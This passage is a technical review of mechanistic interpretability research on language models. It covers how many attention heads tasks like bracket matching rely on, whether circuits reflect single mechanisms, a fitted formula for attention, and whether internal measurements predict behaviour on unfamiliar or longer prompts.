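Three heads are evidently necessary for the direct answer, although this experiment covered only 60 judgements. Minegishi and colleagues did not test the three heads with the others removed, so they may be far from sufficient. The 50% figure is also ambiguous, because every trial appeared in both orders and a model that always chose the first picture would score exactly 50%. If the ablation had left the model matching by familiar objects, the score should have fallen well below 50%.

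The result is limited further by the last column, which shows that the model no longer needed these heads when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. A circuit may therefore account for only one of the ways a model can do a task.

Concentration also varies within a model family. Patching the strongest head changed the logit difference between the two answers by about 1 in Gemma 4 26B and by 11.7 in the 31B version.

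### Bracket matching: from one head to thousands

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found much larger variation on a single kind of task. Their models had to close the brackets in a line of code such as `print(str(819`, which needs two closing brackets. Each number of brackets from one to four is a single token. Rai and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of patching them individually, then kept as many from the top of the ranking as they needed for a faithfulness score of at least 0.9:

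| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | – |
| GPT-2 large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 24 | 50 | – |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

Dashes mark cases in which the model almost never gives the right answer.

These numbers count heads at particular positions in the prompt. GPT-2 XL has only 1,200 heads, but a head that matters at seven tokens counts seven times. The circuits also include every MLP, so the entry of 1 for GPT-2 small means one head at one position plus all of the model's MLPs.

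The count can be large even when the model makes no mistakes. GPT-2 XL is right every time with one or two brackets, but it needs ten entries from the ranking for one bracket and 8,179 for two. The count also does not rise steadily with model size, since the three 7-billion-parameter models never need more than 157.

The counts may be much higher than necessary, though. Scoring heads one at a time can place heads that are useful in combination far down the ranking, as Hu and colleagues found for addition. The 8,179 is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit for that task.

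Several small sets may also do equally well. In Pythia 6.9B, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping groups of four heads. Multiplying the outputs of either group by between 1.1 and 2 raised accuracy with four brackets from 83% to about 100%. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy with three or four brackets from 0% to about 100%.

One head in CodeLlama, taken alone, favours the correct bracket token almost every time, whereas the full model averages 96%. Rai and colleagues conclude that models often contain a reliable mechanism that less reliable components drown out. Like the overshoot in Qwen, this makes it hard to predict the full model from a few components. The ten heads in GPT-2 XL show that the model has what it needs to close four brackets, but the full model always gets this task wrong, so a prediction based only on what those heads favour would be wrong too.

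### One circuit, several mechanisms

A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset. One was addition, and the other was remembering which object is in which box. For each dataset, the study kept the top 5% of connections between components in Llama 3.1 8B and measured faithfulness on both tasks:

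| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed dataset does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, but this doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for both. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both.

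The same thing may happen within one task. The study used several versions of each task, such as questions about the first or the eighth box in a list, and compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

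One-way transfer is hard to interpret because the two versions may use different mechanisms, or one may use everything the other uses and more. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but none of them involve addition or copying a repeated sequence.

### Several circuits, one mechanism

The opposite error is to infer that circuits that look different must use different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple task, copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data and ran the circuit search three times under each condition.

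The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many subgraphs do the same job, and that which one the search finds is somewhat arbitrary.

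Their tests could have detected a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and comparing their circuits with the same tests showed differences in both structure and function.

This weakens arguments based on overlap. In the data-driven study, pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45 (1 means identical connections), compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Repeating the search might produce a difference of that size. The failures to transfer are stronger evidence, but the study's threshold for a failure allowed only for variation among test prompts, not for the possibility that a second search on the same examples would have found a different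 circuit. The two studies used different search methods, so the variation between searches may not be equally large in both.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the way researchers test a circuit can hide missing connections. If a search selects one connection from a head, a strict test keeps only that connection, while a lenient one keeps all of the head's outgoing connections. The lenient test gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than the strict one. Gao and Gao's keep-only tests are lenient, because a head they keep can influence every later component. Their separate experiments on the readers' connections are therefore needed to support the proposed order of steps.

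A circuit's parts may also not keep their roles on new prompts, as Quirke found when moving the clock-arithmetic head's activation from addition to subtraction. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit did better on a similar test. Activations from one type of sentence could control the verb in another, although activations from very simple sentences had a weaker effect and the circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb.

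### Counting something other than heads

A task spread over many attention heads might still be described by a small number of other components, such as neurons. Yao and colleagues' 18 neurons are a tiny share of the roughly 115,000 in the layers they considered. They cite earlier work on agreement by Marks and colleagues (2025), who found circuits with fewer than 250 parts using sparse features. These features are patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts from the model. They also cite Arora and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be just as small. If so, finding a small circuit doesn't necessarily require a separate network.

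However, comparing counts of different kinds of units can mislead. A neuron in Pythia-1B has about 4,100 weights, while an attention head has about 2.1 million, as many as 512 neurons. Measured by weights, the agreement circuit is almost entirely its one head. Yao and colleagues narrowed that head down to a single direction in its 256-dimensional output, which accounted for its whole effect on agreement. Replacing the other 255 dimensions made little difference.

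Attention heads are sometimes a better unit than neurons. On three-bracket prompts, amplifying 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL had no effect, while amplifying five heads raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Rai and colleagues suggest that neurons are less flexible because each one adds a multiple of a fixed vector. A neuron can favour one group of tokens when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so they argue that it can distinguish at most two of the four bracket tasks. An attention head's output has many more degrees of freedom.

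Grouping the heads by shared keys and values gives a somewhat shorter list for the lookup in Qwen3-4B. Every four heads share one set, so the 288 heads in layers 21–29 form only 72 groups. Gao and Gao patched each group's values at the label tokens, using a prompt with the labels exchanged. Three groups accounted for about half of the effect, and one group in layer 24 accounted for a quarter.

The identity of the label therefore passes through a few shared channels, even though no single head that reads from them is necessary. At most twelve heads read from those three groups. But this result covers only the values, not how those heads find the right examples, and half of the label's effect passes through other groups.

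## What head-level accounts have predicted, and how closely

A list of heads can pass a keep-only test and still predict the model's behaviour on other prompts poorly. Keeping only the 189 heads in Qwen3-4B still puts the right label ahead, but by more than twice the full model's margin. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an explanation should specify what would happen under conditions other than those studied. In one of its examples, two explanations of how a translation model handles gender are equally reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs can show which one to act on.

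### Grades of prediction

The easiest predictions give only the sign of an effect, and the hardest give its size on a kind of prompt that was not used to build the account.

| Grade | Example | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Removing these heads will lower the margin | Removing random heads from the same layers |
| Rank | Removing group A will do more harm than removing group B | Ranking the groups by something simpler, such as the size of their output |
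| Size on similar prompts | Removing them will cost 0.7 nats on new prompts of the same kind | The average effect on earlier prompts |
| Size on a new kind of prompt | The margin will go from 1.2 nats with four examples to 2.0 with twelve | A curve fitted to the model's margins with two, four and six examples |

The baselines matter because some predictions need no knowledge of heads. More examples usually help, so anyone could predict that the margin will rise between four examples and twelve. The last baseline in the table is the most demanding, because it uses only the model's outputs. If a curve through the margins at shorter lengths predicts the margin at twelve examples as accurately as the head-level account does, knowing the heads adds nothing to the forecast.

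A prediction can be about an internal quantity, such as where a head attends, or about behaviour, such as the margin or accuracy. Predicting the internal quantity correctly doesn't guarantee predicting behaviour correctly, because a head's effect on the answer depends on what later components do with its output. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, the supporting and opposing roles Wang assigned to heads in Pythia models predicted behaviour on new prompts, but only whether removing a group of heads would lower or raise the margin.

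### A formula for attention

The most precise prediction that Gao and Gao tested concerns attention. An attention head gives each position a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the total over all positions. Take the score of a label from the wrong class as zero, so that each such label counts as 1. If every label from the query's class has score L, then the share of attention on those labels is

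matching share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

where N is the number of labels in the prompt, n the number that match, and c a constant for everything else, including the attention sink at the first token. Each head has its own L and c. For a head with e^L = 4 and c = 10, the share is 24/40 = 0.60 when six of twelve labels match, and 36/55 = 0.65 when nine of eighteen match.

The empirical claim is that L and c stay the same when the prompt changes; the rest of the formula is arithmetic. Gao and Gao first fitted L and c on prompts with twelve examples from two, three, four or six classes, so that six, four, three or two labels matched, respectively. The fitted formula was within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B.

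This test is lenient because each head has four measurements and two adjustable numbers, and because a tolerance of 0.1 is easy to meet for heads that put only a few hundredths of their attention on the matching labels. Llama's result is more convincing because its typical worst error was 0.02.

Gao and Gao then kept each head's constants and predicted its attention on prompts with one example per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, with 69% and 83% of heads within 0.1. They predicted the amount of attention on a new kind of prompt, but not the model's behaviour. The result would be more convincing with a baseline, because many heads put little attention on the matching label when there is only one, so predicting zero for every head might also give a low median error.

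With one example per class, no label repeats, so the readers should put much more attention on the first token, which would make c larger. Yet the formula worked with c unchanged, and Gao and Gao do not explain why.

### Why the formula fails on longer prompts

For prompts with eighteen examples, Gao and Gao aimed for a median error below 0.07. The errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the predictions were too high for 92–94% of heads.

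Each head put a roughly fixed share of its attention on the matching labels, however many there were. One reader head in Qwen put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine. The first token's share was also stable. In the sharpest reader heads, it was 0.34–0.36 in Qwen and 0.42–0.45 in Llama at both prompt lengths. Additional matching labels therefore mostly take attention from the other matching labels.

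The formula would give a constant share if c grew in proportion to prompt length. In the example above, raising c from 10 to 15 gives 36/60 = 0.60, the same as with twelve examples. Part of c might well grow like this, because a longer prompt has more ordinary words to receive attention. But there is only one first token, so to keep its share while the number of matching labels rises by half, its score would have to rise by about 0.4 nats relative to theirs. Gao and Gao say they can describe the fixed shares but not explain them.

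Fixed shares may not fully explain the error either. Increasing the examples from twelve to eighteen, with the same number of classes, can raise the formula's prediction by at most 0.10. If the measured share stayed constant, the error at eighteen examples should therefore exceed the error at twelve by no more than 0.10. In Llama the error at twelve was typically 0.02, so a median error of 0.13 at eighteen suggests that the share on matching labels fell in some heads.

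### From attention to the margin

Even a correct formula for attention would not by itself give the margin. Gao and Gao could work out the margin in a three-layer transformer whose weights they set by hand to carry out the lookup. With a cap on each reader's output, the margin was 0.16 nats with one reader, 0.49 with three, 1.25 with eight and 2.53 with twenty. The margin grows almost in proportion to the number of readers up to eight, but with twenty it is about a fifth less than twenty times the margin with one. In Qwen, the readers also act through later heads and MLPs, and Gao and Gao have no formula for calculating the margin from attention.

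Instead, they made separate predictions about behaviour. For their experiments on natural classes, model size and instruction tuning, they say that they wrote these down before collecting the data. The appendix they cite for them lists measured effects rather than the predictions, so readers can check only the ones that the main text discusses:

| Prediction | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the unnamed late heads helps when word labels are exchanged | Sign | Held in SmolLM3 and Llama, by 0.4 nats |
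| At most ten unnamed heads matter in layers 28–35 of Qwen3-4B | Size | There were 37 |
| Margins rise with model size | Rank | Held |
| With exchanged word labels, Qwen3-1.7B has a negative margin | Sign | +0.14 nats, interval includes zero |
| With rare words as labels, Qwen3-0.6B has a margin below 0.3 nats | Size | 0.62 nats |
| The opposing heads' total effect rises at every model size | Rank | Rose up to 4B, then fell at 8B |
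| Adding the repeat signal raises the margin at every size | Sign | Clear at three sizes; at 4B the interval reaches zero |
| Doubling the added signal raises it further at every size | Rank | Held at three sizes; no further gain at 8B |
| Instruction tuning strengthens the pull of word meanings but not of the examples | Sign | Both grew about 2.5-fold |

Gao and Gao predicted that removing seven late heads would cause a loss of 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured loss was 0.16 nats, but its interval includes both zero and the whole predicted range, so the experiment was too noisy to confirm or refute the prediction. They call it "a prediction to test" and don't say whether they wrote it down before running the experiment.

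The predictions of sign and rank were more accurate than those of size. Both numerical limits in the table were wrong, as was the target for attention at eighteen examples. The correct predictions were also fairly easy to make, because larger models usually do better and Wei and colleagues (2023) had already found, without looking at any heads, that only large models follow exchanged labels.

Gao and Gao had more success with a prediction about training. Their small transformer learned the lookup without a repeat signal, and they reasoned that this was because the signal was not useful on its training data. They changed the data to make it useful, expecting new models to develop it. Four of five new runs learned the task, and all four developed the signal. These four models had margins of 8.7–9.1 nats on prompts with repeats and 1.8–2.3 nats on prompts without, whereas models trained on the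 original data had similar margins on both.

The difference in margins alone is weak evidence, because any model that learned the new data should show it. One direction in the residual stream partly controls this difference, which is more informative. In two runs, pushing the residual stream along that direction towards "no repeats" cut the margin on prompts with repeats from about 9 nats to around 1, while random pushes of the same size left it at 6 to 7. In the other two runs, the same push had little more effect than a random one.

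### Carrying a finding to another model

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five things about a mechanism that could carry over from one model to another: what a component does, where it sits, when it appears in training, how it connects to other components, and which region of the space of possible weights it occupies.

Trott tested where and when heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on, emerge in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000 in every size, somewhat earlier and more steeply in larger models. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing. A single curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest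 head's attention, but Trott fitted that curve to all the runs, so the figure measures how similar the runs were, not how well the curve would predict a new run.

When comparing models, Gao and Gao count a step as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, the effect's interval excludes zero, and the control stays within noise. The effect sizes differ by up to a factor of three between models. The readers are in layers 21–29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B but are spread over layers 14–27 of 28 in Llama.

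They also expect some parts, such as an attention sink, to exist in every transformer that does the task, and say that a model that does it without them would refute their account. They leave open the number and strength of the heads, so for a fourth model the account predicts what kinds of parts to look for, but not how large a margin those parts will produce.

### Small transformers with predictable outputs

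Researchers have come closer to predicting the size of a behaviour in small transformers, where they control the training data and can calculate the best possible answer. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained such models on sequences of biased dice rolls, on linear regression, and on Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. In their main tests, each model had to infer from the sequence which of three possible tasks, such as three different dice, it was seeing.

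They define a task's vector as the model's average hidden state on long sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks. On a shorter sequence, the hidden state h is approximately

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

where μ is the overall average, the θs are the task vectors and ν depends on the latest symbol. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1. Yan and colleagues found that they closely follow the probability of each task given the sequence so far.

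For example, there might be just two dice, one fair and one loaded to land on six half the time, both equally likely at first. The loaded die is three times as likely to roll a six, so after one six the weights should be 0.75 for the loaded die and 0.25 for the fair one. The model should then give another six a probability of 0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/6, or about 0.42.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the weights control the output by setting them to random values and comparing the model's predictions with the corresponding mixture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.03 for dice and 0.06 for Markov chains, down from 0.11 and 0.23 for the unaltered model. That baseline is easy to beat, because there is no reason for the unaltered model's predictions to match a randomly chosen mixture. A better control used the same plane of directions but assigned the task vectors wrongly,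 which left the divergence at 0.14–0.20.

The equation predicted the size of the behaviour closely, but it has limits even in small models. For Markov chains, it explained only 60% and 52% of the variation in the last two layers. It also failed on sequences with a hidden string of matched brackets, because the model had to remember the earlier brackets and no short summary could replace them.

The model uses a different part of its hidden state for tasks outside the training set. For Markov chains, deleting the directions of the task vectors removed all of the model's gain from context on familiar tasks but only 13% of its gain on new ones. Deleting a nearly perpendicular set of directions removed 2% of the gain on familiar tasks and almost 100% on new ones. A prediction based on the task vectors alone would miss most of what the model does with a new task.

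Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar division in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. One mechanism is an induction head, which works for any chain. The other averages information about neighbouring pairs of symbols into a task vector, which a later MLP uses to retrieve a memorised chain. When Gibson and colleagues moved the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the model's predictions followed the chain the vector came from.

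The number of chains in the training data largely determines which mechanism a model uses. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them. With between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, models first formed an induction head and later switched to memorising. In these models, the induction head's attention is a good indicator of whether the model will handle an unfamiliar chain. A model without an induction head might still handle new chains, because a simplified version of the task-vector mechanism could also do so if it had enough dimensions and sufficiently varied training data.

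Gibson and colleagues also predicted how long the induction head takes to form. In the simplest case, training time should grow as N/log N, where N is the length of the training sequences, so going from 256 symbols to 512 should multiply it by about 1.8. Experiments matched this scaling, but the scaling does not hold for more sophisticated optimisers and ways of encoding position. The prediction concerns sequence length during training, not the effect of a longer prompt on a trained model.

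There is much less evidence from large models. Yan and colleagues examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on word tasks such as antonyms. In 11 of them, the hidden states moved towards the right task vector as examples accumulated. They call this evidence observational because they did not set the models' weights or test the effect on the output. Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has yet found the circuit that retrieves task vectors in large language models.

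### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Some studies test whether internal measurements can predict how a model will handle inputs unlike those it was trained or tested on, without working out the full mechanism. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the second, the brackets must also nest properly. The models saw no training strings that satisfy the first rule but not the second, such as "())(".

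Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Knowing whether a model had one improved the prediction over using only the number of layers and other training settings, which is the right baseline here. In 79 models that turned statements into questions, the presence of a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which grammatical rule the model would follow.

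Li and colleagues ablated the heads in the bracket models by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of predictive head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but models with the other type got better. Heads of this second type were a sign that the model had learned the rule, even though they interfered with its use. A head that opposes a behaviour can therefore be as useful for forecasting it as one that supports it.

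The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of 0.24. A head that seems unimportant on the prompts in a study may therefore matter a lot on others. However, the models were tiny, and the method requires hundreds of them to compare.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used directions in the residual stream, rather than heads, to predict whether one larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered correctly. For name completion, one set of directions records whether the repeated name came first or second. Their best method copies that information from a new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change in the way the model's answer to the new prompt implies,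 the method predicts that this answer is correct.

They tried ten changes to the prompts across five tasks. The score below is the chance that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column has the best of four scores based on the model's output probabilities:

| Task and change | Accuracy before and after | Confidence | Copying method |
|---|---|---|---|
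| Price comparison, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name completion, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Instruction following, increased length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The copying method was the best method on eight of the ten changes. It helped most where researchers already understood the mechanism well, as with name completion, and less on multiple-choice questions that mix many subjects. It did worse than simple confidence when length increased.

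Huang and colleagues found that directions with a causal role in the answer were the most reliable predictors, whereas Li and colleagues got good predictions from heads that worked against the rule. The two results are compatible. Across many separately trained models, a head can indicate which rule a model learned without helping to apply it. Within one model, a feature that doesn't help produce the answer is less likely to stay correlated with correctness when the prompts change. A causal role doesn't guarantee good prediction, though. Some early-layer directions had strong effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

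The copying method also needs the model's activations and answer on the new prompt, so it can help catch errors but can't forecast what the model will do. It separates right answers from wrong ones but doesn't estimate the margin.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition that does require a forecast. Entrants get an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will also solve most variants of the problem. The organisers generate the variants from a symbolic version of each solution, so they can change the numbers and compute the new answer. They planned 150 training problems, 30 private test problems and at least eight models.

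On a sample with one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time. A classifier that used internal signs of confidence while the model reasoned was right 69% of the time. The uncertainties were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the first classifier was barely better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

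### Longer prompts

None of these studies uses a large model's components to predict how far a longer prompt will shift its behaviour. Yan and colleagues come closest, but they measured an internal quantity rather than behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 statements from one of three personas and fitted its hidden state as a mixture of three persona vectors. The weight on the persona the statements came from rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128.

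They took this setting from Bigelow and colleagues (2025), who had tracked the model's belief about its persona through its behaviour, but they did not use the weights to predict that behaviour. To get the probability of a particular reply from a weight of 0.95, we would also need to know how later layers turn the weight into words.

For the "foo" and "bar" prompts, using the heads to forecast the margin at eighteen examples would require knowing the readers' attention at that length, which the formula failed to predict. It would also require knowing how the opposing heads respond. Removing those heads nearly triples the margin at twelve examples, so a modest change in their strength could outweigh a change in the readers. A curve fitted to the margins at shorter lengths would need no information about either group of heads, but nobody has compared the two approaches.
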